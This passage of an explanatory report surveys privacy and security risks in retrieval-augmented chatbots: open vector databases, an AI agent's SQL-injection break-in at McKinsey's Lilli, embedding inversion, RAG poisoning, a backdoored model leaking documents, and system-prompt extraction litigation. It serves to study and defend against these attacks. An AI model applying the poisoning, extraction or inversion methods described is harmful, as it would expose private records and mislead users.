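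Microsoft applied the ReLeak fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install but also had little control over how long they stayed exposed. Ravia believed that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Rules that keep Copilot away from labelled files could still have reduced what leaked if they worked, but in early 2026 they failed for some emails.

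## Databases left open or broken into

The leaks described so far passed through a chatbot or an assistant, where a permission filter or a screening tool could have stopped them. Someone who connects directly to the vector database bypasses both. The pump firm's chatbot software applies the filter by adding a condition to each search, so an intruder who searches without that condition can read all 50,000 chunks. The intruder doesn't need clever questions either, because anyone with access to a database can list its contents.

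### Why prototypes end up on the internet

A vector database is as sensitive as the documents that went into it, because it usually stores the text of the chunks alongside the lists of numbers. Orca Security looked inside open databases of several brands and found patients' diagnoses and photographs, along with face-recognition records linked to employees. Such a database can even be easier to search than the original documents, because the indexing software has already gathered text from scattered files into one place.

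Many of these databases also start without a password. Chroma, a popular open-source one, does not require a login unless the operator turns that feature on. This suits a developer testing an idea on a laptop, but the developer may later copy the database to a rented server for colleagues to use, and nothing forces anyone to add a password then. UpGuard notes that Elasticsearch, an older search database, also used to have logins off by default, and that its makers changed this after frequent leaks.

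In November 2024 the security company Trend Micro found around 240 open servers on the internet running the vector database Chroma, and only around 40 that required a login. For Weaviate, another vector database, it found over 70 open servers and just over 40 that required a login. Trend Micro confirmed on its own installation that a visitor to an open Chroma server can read the stored documents.

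In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases that it could reach. It requested a list of each database's collections (named groups of documents) and then their contents, and got data from 406 databases. The rest either blocked access or were empty. UpGuard does not separate the two, so the share without a password was at least 35% and may have been much higher. Most of the 406 contained little more than experiments, though 60% had more than one collection, which suggests someone had done more than install the software.

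UpGuard's count of 1,170 includes databases that refused access, so its count of 406 is the fairer comparison with Trend Micro's 240. The two companies may also have searched differently. The scans therefore do not show that open databases became five times as common in five months.

### The Canva survey

One of the open databases belonged to My Jedai, a very small Russian company whose customers build chatbots from their own files. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes the database's 341 collections, which ranged from mystical teachings to support chats from Russian technology companies. One collection held survey responses from designers in the Creators programme at Canva, an Australian design-software company. It contained 571 email addresses, with each person's country and answers to 51 questions about their work and experience of the programme.

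An exposed email address does little harm on its own, but a criminal who also had the survey answers could pose as Canva and offer each designer something they had asked for. A competitor could learn what the designers disliked about the programme and how to contact them.

UpGuard could not tell why the survey was in a chatbot's database, or how it had reached My Jedai, a Russian company that used a server in Estonia. My Jedai secured the database within a day of UpGuard's warning on 1 May 2025. Canva could not have found the leak by checking its own servers, because the exposed copy was stored elsewhere.

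### A flaw that made passwords useless

A password does not protect a database if the server acts on requests before checking the password. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found this flaw in Chroma's Python server. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026), an attacker could make the server download a malicious AI model and run code from it before the login check. The server rejected the request only after the code had run.

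The flaw, numbered CVE-2026-45829, affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.8. More than 73% of the Chroma servers exposed to the internet were running a vulnerable version. The flaw does not affect installations that use Chroma's alternative Rust front end or that can be reached only from an internal network. By 21 May 2026, Chroma's developers had released version 1.5.9 but had not officially confirmed that it fully fixed the flaw. ThaiCERT therefore advised operators to keep the Python server off the public internet.

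### The break-in at McKinsey

Most of Lilli, McKinsey's assistant for its consultants, required a login. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at the system without giving the agent any credentials.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* explains that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses to which other software sends requests. Twenty-two of them required no login. One of these recorded users' searches in a database and built part of its database command from text in the request. This allows SQL injection, an old attack in which someone puts commands into that text and the database runs them. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the production database. CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

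CodeWall reported that the agent could reach:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| Chunks in the RAG store | 3.68 million |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations |

The agent could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how the assistant behaves. A later section covers what an attacker can do with that kind of access.

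The figures measure how much data was accessible, not how much CodeWall took. The company says it limited its testing to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and measure their extent. The agent still retrieved employee identifiers and, by combining the injection with a second flaw, read individual employees' search histories.

McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that "client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation. This is consistent with CodeWall's account, because an employee's search history is not necessarily client data, though a consultant's searches can easily reveal what a client is planning.

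A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and McKinsey's statement does not mention how far back its logs go. CodeWall's founder said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. The evidence for the amounts is also weak. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* (2026) describes the exposure as alleged and lists only CodeWall's report, and CodeWall has a product to sell. However, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability, and CodeWall's founder said that McKinsey staff had read and amended the report before publication.

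Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares the case with the unprotected chat logs that Fowler found, which it attributes to the repair business Sears Home Services. In both cases, basic, familiar security failures exposed an unusually large amount of conversation.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An intruder who can read Lilli's chunks doesn't need their embeddings. Embeddings matter when an organisation keeps them apart from the text. For example, a hospital might send only embeddings to an outside search service, then use the record number the service returns to look up the best match on its own computers. The service never receives a patient's record, but it might be able to reconstruct one from its embedding, a process called embedding inversion.

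Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how well it can work. Their attacker has a stolen embedding *e* and can run the embedding model φ that produced it, for example through a public paid service. The aim is to find the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the attacker trains a language model to guess the text from its embedding. The training data is ordinary text paired with its embeddings, which anyone can produce in bulk. Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages for one embedding model, and gave the cost of embedding that many passages with OpenAI's service as $35.

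Suppose the stolen embedding came from the sentence "Pump 12 failed at Hillside on Monday". The first guess might be "The pump at the hospital stopped working", which has the right subject but lacks the details. The attacker embeds this guess and gives a second model, the corrector, the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. The corrector then writes a better guess. The attacker repeats this many times, keeping the guesses whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

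For passages of 32 tokens, or roughly 24 words, the first guess alone was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept in each round, 92% were. Accuracy fell sharply for longer texts:

| Embedding model and text | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Word-overlap score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, an open model; Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002; web pages | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
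| OpenAI's ada-002; web pages | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |

The likely reason is that an embedding has the same number of values however long the text is. OpenAI's model produces 1,536 values, which is 48 per token for a 32-token passage but only 12 per token for a 128-token passage, about the length of a typical 100-word chunk. On collections whose texts averaged 125 tokens or more, the word-overlap score was between 51 and 65, so an attacker would recover many of the words but seldom a whole passage.

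However, the rate of exact recovery is a poor guide to the harm. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names. An inexact reconstruction that contains the right name can still reveal that someone was a patient.

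### What newer attacks achieve

The problem persists in newer commercial embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used the same method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a question to a chatbot. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With a Mistral model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

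These results probably understate what a patient attacker could do. The researchers allowed only five rounds of correction, kept one candidate at a time, and recovered 11.1% of general requests from GTR. The 2023 attack had reached 92% on the same model with longer runs and more familiar text. However, the health-related requests may have been easy to guess because many begin the same way, and they were not medical records.

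*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that does not need to be trained separately for each embedding model. It uses a general language model to guess the text and improve the guesses. The attack recovers the text's main meaning, but the attacker must still be able to run the embedding model.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator to convert vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The method relies on the fact that different models give the same sentence different numbers but arrange texts in similar patterns, with complaints about alarms near one another and far from pay slips. The translator learned to produce vectors that looked like the known model's, to preserve the distances between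 texts, and to return each vector to its starting point when translating back.

They then applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o classified the output as revealing some information about 80% of the emails. The text was rough. For example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a sentence about an upcoming expense statement. Other outputs included the names of people or companies.

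The translator needs many vectors to train on. In one test, it matched 81% of texts to the right vector after training on 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1% after training on 10,000. On that evidence, the pump firm's 50,000 chunks would be just enough. However, the attackers' own texts in this test came from the same collection as the hidden ones, and an attacker would seldom have texts that close to the firm's pump repair records. When translators trained on general questions and answers were tested on medical records, they matched between 1% and 60% of the records for embedding models with different designs.

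Keeping the model's name secret gives little protection. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the model behind a search system by sending it carefully chosen queries and comparing the documents it returned with those each candidate model would return. The attacker needs a list of likely models and access to the same documents, so the method works better against a store of public documents than against one of private tickets.

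Deleting a record may not immediately remove the risk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that text can still be reconstructed from embeddings that a database has only marked as deleted.

### Keeping intruders away from the database

Requiring a login takes little effort and would have blocked public access to the databases that UpGuard read. Network isolation, which lets a database accept connections only from approved machines, adds protection if the login fails. If only the pump firm's chatbot server could reach its Chroma database, an attacker on the internet could not exploit the 2026 flaw directly.

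Neither measure, applied to the database alone, would have stopped CodeWall's agent, because its commands arrived through Lilli's own software, which needed access to the database. Requiring a login on the 22 endpoints would have kept out a stranger, but not a dishonest employee. Limiting what each part of the software could do would also have helped. An endpoint that records searches needs to add entries to one table, but not to read chat messages or change system prompts.

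A firm that installs a retriever or language model from an outside supplier must also trust that supplier. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a tampered language model that behaved normally until a hidden trigger made it leak retrieved documents in disguised form.

### Encrypting the store

Encryption at rest keeps data on disk in a scrambled form that is useless without the key. It protects the data if a disk is stolen or a backup is misplaced, but not if someone gets into a running database through the application, because the software decrypts the data to answer each request.

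In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypted both the chunks and the embeddings with keys tied to each user. After the user logs in, the system decrypts that user's part of the store and searches it normally. Processing ten chunks took 2.3 seconds with the simpler of two schemes and 6.4 seconds with the other, which also checks for tampering. Nearly all of this time went to encrypting and storing the chunks, which happens only once. Decrypting the ten chunks took 3 to 6 milliseconds.

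That time grows with the number of chunks the user is allowed to search, because the design decrypts all of them, not just those in the answer. If it kept growing at the same rate, 50,000 chunks would take about 12 seconds per question with the simpler scheme and 24 with the other. The pump firm could save time by keeping a decrypted copy in memory, but an intruder on that machine might then read it. The scheme blocked every attack in the tests, but the attackers did not have a valid user's key, which an employee who logs in and asks too many questions would have.

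Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and return an encrypted result that only the key's owner can read. This addresses a different threat, a hosting company that might look at its customers' data. However, *GoldenRetriever* (2026) reports that picking the top *k* chunks entirely under encryption can take more than 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question, even for a modest collection. The paper's system instead returns every chunk above a set similarity score, which avoids ranking them and is much faster.

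Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a billion vectors with an encrypted query in 2.3 seconds and found on average 90% of the ten best matches. They saved time by sorting the vectors into groups and searching only the most promising groups. Encryption hides the query from the server, but not which groups each search opens. An observer could use this information alone to work out 72% of the map of neighboring groups. Opening a fixed set of extra groups as decoys cut the figure to about 2%.

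A lighter approach is to scramble the vectors so that they can still be compared. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) presents a scheme that lets a cloud server find the stored vectors closest to an encrypted question without revealing how the stored vectors relate to one another. The scheme is designed to resist inversion.

### Adding noise or projecting the vectors

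Adding a little random noise to every embedding once looked like a practical defence. In the 2023 experiments, it reduced search quality by only 2% but cut one measure of reconstruction to 13% of its original level. The noise disrupts the corrector, which has to compare a noisy target with the noisy embedding of its guess.

An attacker who expects noise can reconstruct the text better. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only noisy examples to train a separate model that cleans the embeddings before they are inverted. This improved the same measure of reconstruction by about 154% over the standard attack on noisy embeddings. The standard attack does badly on such embeddings, so the improved reconstructions may still contain many errors. Even so, a test against the standard attack overstates how much protection noise gives.

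Random projection multiplies every embedding by a secret grid of random numbers, *R*, to produce a shorter one:

$$x' = Rx$$

If the system applies the same random projection to the question as to the stored texts, texts that were close together stay roughly close, and the search still works. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, reduced each embedding to 100 numbers and then tried to extract data through the chatbot. In a store of Enron emails, the number of leaked email addresses, web addresses and telephone numbers fell from 217 to 3.

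The drop in answer quality depended on the language model. On questions about European human-rights cases, the answer score fell from 97.3 to 95.4 with one small model, but from 97.2 to 66.7 with an even smaller one. It is also unclear why the method works so well. The researchers attribute its success to projection changing which chunks the search returns. But the chatbot still receives a readable chunk, and in a store full of private emails the replacement would be private too. It would be unwise to rely on the method before others have repeated the result with larger models.

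The researchers expressly excluded stolen vectors from the experiment. When vectors are stolen, the protection depends on keeping *R* secret. If the pump firm stores *R* on the same server as the database, an intruder can take both and train an inversion model on projected embeddings.

An attacker might not need to steal the grid. Each known pair of an original embedding and its projected version gives a set of linear equations for the numbers in *R*. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, 1,536 independent pairs are enough to solve for all of them. The pump firm's store includes 12,000 chunks from product manuals, which customers already have. If the intruder knows the embedding model and can match stolen vectors to manual passages, perhaps from labels in the database, the manuals would provide enough pairs to work out *R*, and the intruder could then start on the personnel files.

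## Harm to individuals and the spread of false information

Most of the harm from an exposed document comes later, when somebody acts on it. In this section, a chain of events is documented if it has happened to real people, demonstrated if researchers have carried it out in a test, and only plausible if each step could happen but nobody has published an example. Exposures from document stores are well documented, but most of what might follow them is not.

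### What exposure does to the people in the documents

Some facts cause harm as soon as one particular person reads them. Suppose an employee asks the pump firm's staff chatbot who is covering for a colleague, and the answer mentions the colleague's treatment for depression. The firm cannot undo that disclosure the way it can replace a stolen password, because the employee already knows about the treatment. The same is true if the answer reveals a colleague's salary or disciplinary warning.

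The French time-tracking company's chatbot gave strangers a ticket in which an employee disputed lost overtime, and WotNot's publicly accessible files included medical records. The reports of these exposures don't cover what happened to the people named, so a consequence such as a lost promotion is plausible but not documented.

In targeted phishing, a criminal uses accurate details to win a victim's trust. The nurse's ticket contains her name, direct number, hospital and pump model, and the date of the fault. A caller who mentions the pump's alarm last Tuesday will sound like the firm's support desk, and could then ask for her hospital login. Identity fraud usually requires more, such as a copy of a passport, but WotNot's files also included identity documents.

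For both crimes, only the exposure is documented. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* summarises research in which the security company Legit Security found hundreds of open model servers and vector databases leaking emails, financial records and access keys. The OECD classes the exposure as an incident because it breached confidentiality, and mentions no later fraud. This is weak evidence that no fraud occurred, because fraud victims seldom learn where the criminal got their details.

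A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it, by suggesting things about them that no document states. For example, a rota might show a technician absent every other Thursday, and his parking claims for those days might come from a kidney clinic. If his manager asks why he is hard to reach on Thursdays, the assistant could combine these records and suggest that he is on dialysis. He may only be driving his mother there, but his manager may now treat him as ill. This example is only plausible, whereas researchers have demonstrated membership inference, the risk in the addiction clinic example.

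### When the answer about a person is false

In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax confronted the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with a false Google "AI overview" and cancelled his concert because of it, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM. His legal claim states that the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online. The First Nation later apologised publicly. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that MacIsaac is seeking $1.5 million and is arguing that Google is liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the claims. Google's summaries draw on the public web, not on an organisation's private store.

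Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* describes the case as mistaken identity, which could also happen in a private store. Suppose the pump firm employs two people called Anna Berg, one of whom has received a written warning. Her staff number is at the top of the letter, but the chunking software has put it in a separate chunk from the warning. A manager considering the other Anna Berg for promotion asks about her record, and the assistant reports the warning.

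This error is also a privacy harm, because information about a person does not have to be true to count as personal data. The manager knows the assistant can search personnel files, so the false answer looks like a genuine record. Berg cannot dispute it because she doesn't know the conversation took place. The answer also reveals the other woman's warning to a manager who may have no right to know about it.

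### Forgeries and fragments

Leaked documents can also mislead the public. In the clearest documented case, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union. The documents included confidential emails from November 2020, and some of the material appeared on the internet. In January 2021, EMA announced that the hackers had first altered some of the emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Cybercriminals manipulated COVID-19 vaccine files before sharing them* reports that a post on the dark web linked to the files under the title "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!"

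A forger who starts from a real email already has the right names, dates and tone, and may need to change only one sentence. A journalist who checks the other details will find them correct. To prove that the email was altered, the organisation may have to publish the confidential original. Real project names and reference numbers similarly help someone impersonate an employee.

True passages can also mislead when read out of context. According to Security Affairs, the agency found that some of the correspondence had appeared incomplete or with added comments. Regulators raise objections as part of their job, so their emails are full of them, and a reader who sees an objection without the reply may assume that nobody answered it. A RAG store makes such selection easy because its documents are already split into chunks. One chunk of a pump test report might record that a valve failed at −10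 °C, while the next explains that the engineers were deliberately testing it beyond its limits.

The EMA documents did not come from a RAG store. There appears to be no public case of anyone using documents from a RAG store for fraud or disinformation, so forgery and selective quotation are only plausible risks for these stores.

### How a draft becomes a recall rumour

A chatbot can spread false information without any leak or attacker by presenting a draft or an outdated paper as official policy. The similarity score measures what a text is about, not whether anyone approved it. The software that prepares the documents can worsen the problem because it often removes running headers, where many firms print the word "DRAFT".

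Parts of this problem have been demonstrated. In the 2020 test on world leaders, an outdated document store led to outdated answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone.

Suppose the pump firm suspects a fault in its P3. An engineer drafts a safety notice telling hospitals to stop using the P3 and return it if tests confirm the fault. The tests find no fault, and the final notice only asks hospitals to clean a sensor once a month. Both versions stay in the manuals folder, which the public chatbot searches.

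| What happens | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The software indexes the draft along with the final notice. | A document owner who removes the draft when the final notice comes out |
| A nurse asks whether she can keep using her P3. The draft ranks first because it is about whether to use the pump, while the final notice is about cleaning. | A version label that limits the search to approved, current documents |
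| The chatbot tells her to stop using the pump and return it. The words "if tests confirm the fault" were in another chunk. | A source link, if she opens it and sees that the document is a draft |
| She sends colleagues a screenshot, and one of them posts that the firm is recalling the P3. | A document owner whom the hospital can reach quickly for a correction |
| The firm denies the recall, but the screenshot is genuine and the denial looks like a cover-up. | Very little |

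The chain of events is only plausible, but it requires nothing more unusual than an untidy folder. The version label is probably the best way to break the chain, because it keeps the draft away from the model and requires nothing of the nurse. The firm has to store the label with every chunk, as it does with permissions, and the document's owner has to change it from "current" to "superseded" when a new version comes out.

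A source link is weaker than a version label because the nurse has to open it, and a screenshot may not include it. The link also gives her the whole draft if she has permission to open the file. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracing answers to their sources to reduce misinformation. There seem to be no published tests of how many false answers version labels prevent.

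### Planting a false document

Poisoning means adding or altering documents in a store so that the chatbot gives false or harmful answers. Anyone could try to poison the pump firm's store by filing a support ticket that recommends the wrong cleaning fluid. The ticket need not contain hidden instructions, so a classifier that looks for them may miss it.

A planted text has to meet two requirements. The retriever must pick it, and the model must then believe it, in the sense of repeating its claim. The chance that it produces a false answer is therefore

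$$\Pr[\text{false answer}]=\Pr[\text{retrieved}]\times\Pr[\text{believed}\mid\text{retrieved}]$$

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each planted text from two parts. The first resembled the target question so that the system would retrieve the text, and the second, written by a language model, stated a false answer as fact. The attackers could not read the document store or query the system's language model. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three collections and planted five texts per question among 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine ones. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the system gave the attackers' answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

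Zou and colleagues also tested each part separately. These are the results for the first collection, where the retriever returned five texts per question:

| Planted texts | Average number among the five retrieved | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble the question but make no claim | 5.0 | 3% |
| Make the claim only | 2.4 | 69% |
| Do both | 4.8 | 97% |

In the second collection, the claims were already so similar to the questions that they succeeded every time without the first part.

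The last row also helps explain the high success rate, because it shows that nearly everything the model received was false. The model had little correct evidence to counter the planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more correct texts to one store, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. The success rate of another attack, whose texts are each designed to work alone, fell only from 88% to 50%.

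An attacker who knows what a store contains can therefore look for questions that only a few documents answer correctly. The pump firm may have hundreds of chunks about the blocked-line alarm but only one about the cleaning fluid for a new sensor. A competitor who has already extracted the firm's tickets could see which subjects have little coverage and could copy the style of a genuine ticket.

### Stronger models and defences

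*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited the attacker to one document of up to 100 words. It compared five ways of writing that document on eight models, using questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. With GPT-5.5, a plain false statement succeeded on 30% to 46% of the questions, depending on the collection. A text that presented the correct answer as out of date succeeded on 69% to 91%. This text exploits the fact that RAG is supposed to let newer documents override what a model learned in training.

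They also tested five defences on six of the models, excluding GPT-5.5. The table gives the success rate of the "out of date" text on two of these models, and its range across the three collections.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–91% | 66–83% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74–94% | 61–84% |
| Group the passages and filter out inconsistent ones | 69–74% | 59–62% |
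| Tell the model to be sceptical of the passages | 16–37% | 19–45% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 12–33% | 10–29% |
| Compare the passages with the model's own knowledge | 4–8% | 52–77% |

Comparing the passages with the model's knowledge nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2, but the test used general-knowledge questions. No model learned in training what the pump firm wrote in a safety notice last week, so this defence would probably protect a private store much less. Voting does not depend on the model's knowledge, but it needs several correct passages, and the firm may have only one.

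Another defence, *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), relies on planted texts resembling one another. It groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes the most suspicious group. With GPT-5 as the language model and five planted texts per question, attacks succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time. An attacker who knew about the defence and made the texts less alike succeeded 23% of the time against an older model, compared with 77% when the defence was off.

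The software removes only groups of three or more documents, so a single planted document would get through. It can also mistake legitimate repetition for an attack. When the researchers added correct passages that paraphrased one another, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. That would be a problem for the pump firm, whose manuals for similar pumps give much of the same advice.

Results for such filters can be too optimistic. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that at least 8 of 21 published evaluations used planted texts that were easy to spot because they contained the target question word for word. Filters can also cause harm. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared.

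A firm can also make planted texts harder to retrieve by combining search by meaning with ordinary keyword search. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested attacks that need two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. With search by meaning alone, 19 of 50 attacks got both documents into the top five. With the combined search, none did, though attacks designed for both kinds of search still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. Many firms already combine the two because it improves search results, so they may already have this protection.

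### Attackers who can write to the database

An attacker with write access to the database can remove the correct documents instead of competing with them. In a demonstration of what someone could do to an open Chroma database, UpGuard added misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to resources the attacker controlled. UpGuard does not report that anyone has done this to a real company.

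Voting and similar defences fail once the correct text is gone, because they have nothing accurate to compare with the false text. Version labels also fail if they are in the same database, because the attacker can mark a false chunk as approved and current. A source link could still help if it opens the original file rather than the stored chunk, since the nurse could see that the two differ. Tran and colleagues also describe methods for tracing a bad answer to the documents that caused it, so that an operator can remove them after the first complaint.

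Tracing would not help against an attacker who had rewritten Lilli's system prompts, as CodeWall's agent could have done. The system prompt reaches the model with every question, whereas a false document affects only the questions that retrieve it. An attacker could have used the prompt to make the assistant leave a particular risk out of all its advice, and McKinsey's staff would have found nothing wrong in the document store. There is no sign that anyone did this. A separate record of approved prompts would make such a change easier to detect.

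## Trade secrets and copyrighted works

When one of the pump firm's design notes leaks, the firm is the main victim, because a rival can use the note to build a better valve. Trade-secret law determines whether the firm can stop the rival or claim compensation. The publisher of the technical standards in the same document store may also sue the firm for copyright infringement if the chatbot copies them without permission.

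### What makes a design note a trade secret

In the United States, companies can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In the European Union, each member state has its own law based on Directive 2016/943. The Act and the directive apply nearly the same three tests. The information must be secret, it must have value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out.

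Suppose a design note explains why a valve fails in the cold. The firm intends to keep such notes from the public chatbot, so the last column covers the case where the permission filter has failed.

| Test | Behind the staff assistant | Behind the public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Yes, if the employees who can read it must keep it confidential | Yes at first, but not once the content spreads; doubtful if an ordinary question brings it up |
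| Valuable because secret | Yes, since a competitor would have to repeat the tests | Yes, for as long as it stays secret |
| Reasonable steps | Probably, if the filter limits it to staff who need it | Depends on how the filter failed and what else the firm did |

US courts do not demand perfect security. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Judge Brasher, 2024), a company encrypted its database of life-insurance rates and licensed its software to customers. One defendant got access with a misleading email that the company did not check. The appeals court still found the company's precautions reasonable, though it said a second login step might have been wise.

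By that standard, the pump firm should not lose its claim over a single software fault in the filter, especially if it had tested the filter and repaired it quickly. A firm would have a much weaker case if it put design notes behind a public chatbot with no filter and only instructed the model not to reveal them.

The note may also reach someone who did nothing wrong, such as a nurse who asks the public chatbot why her pump's valve sticks. According to Brasher, a person who receives a secret by accident can become liable for using it after learning that it is a secret. The firm would therefore want to warn every recipient quickly, but it may not know whom to contact because its public chatbot has no accounts.

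### Collecting answers that anyone may have

Compulife, which has an insurance database, let anyone request an unlimited number of quotes on its website. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, or about 124 a second, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The trial judge settled on a range of 3 million to 43.5 million. The competitors used the quotes on their own websites, and Compulife's sales fell.

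The appeals court accepted that a single quote was not secret, since anyone could get one. But the whole compilation could still be a trade secret, because a person could hardly have gathered it by hand. The court held that acquiring a secret can be improper even if it breaks no other law. It compared the bot to secret aerial photography, which an earlier court had found improper. The court noted that scraping, or automated copying from websites, is often legitimate, but these defendants had copied Compulife's code to make their bot's requests work.

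The competitors had to pay $184,226 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in February 2025. The competitors had also copied 84% of the code behind Compulife's web form, but most of that code was too obvious or too standard for copyright to cover. The Southern District of Florida's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025) rejected what was left of the copyright claim, leaving the trade-secret judgment in place.

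The ruling fits the pump firm's 30,000 ticket chunks fairly well. Any visitor can learn about one fault from the chatbot, but the whole collection shows which parts fail, how often and at which hospitals. The firm's difficulty is that its store is small enough for a determined competitor to copy by hand. Fetching everything would take about 23,000 questions, by the estimate in the section on questioning the chatbot. At one question a minute, that is 383 hours, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work.

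The court treated manual and automated collection differently. One of the defendants, Rutstein (2024), challenged this distinction in his petition to the Supreme Court. He argued that the statute exempts lawful means of acquisition, so copying public data by machine should be no more improper than copying it by hand. McCarthy, in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, a critique of an earlier ruling in the same case, points out that two other federal appeals courts had recently narrowed liability for scraping, although under a different statute.

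The line is blurred, as the critics say, but a collection is valuable partly because it takes time to assemble, and a bot removes the need for that time. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so a judge elsewhere could side with Rutstein.

The EU directive can be read to support both views. It prohibits unauthorised copying of a holder's electronic files, along with other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". It also allows people to study and test a publicly available product, though, according to its preamble, a contract may forbid this. A competitor would describe asking 23,000 questions as testing a product, while the pump firm would call it copying its files.

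A European firm may have a second claim that does not depend on secrecy. Under the EU's database right, a company that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from taking a substantial part of it. It can also stop repeated, systematic taking of small parts if this conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably harms the company's interests. Investment in creating the data does not count, so the right is more likely to cover tickets that customers sent in than test results the firm produced itself.

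### Making a chatbot reveal its instructions

OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on non-medical users, then entered dozens of prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal how it worked. The target was the chatbot's system prompt rather than a document store, but the legal question is the same for both.

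Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, Pathway argued that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering and that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway accessed anything non-public. Reverse engineering means finding out how a product works by examining it, and US trade-secret law expressly permits it.

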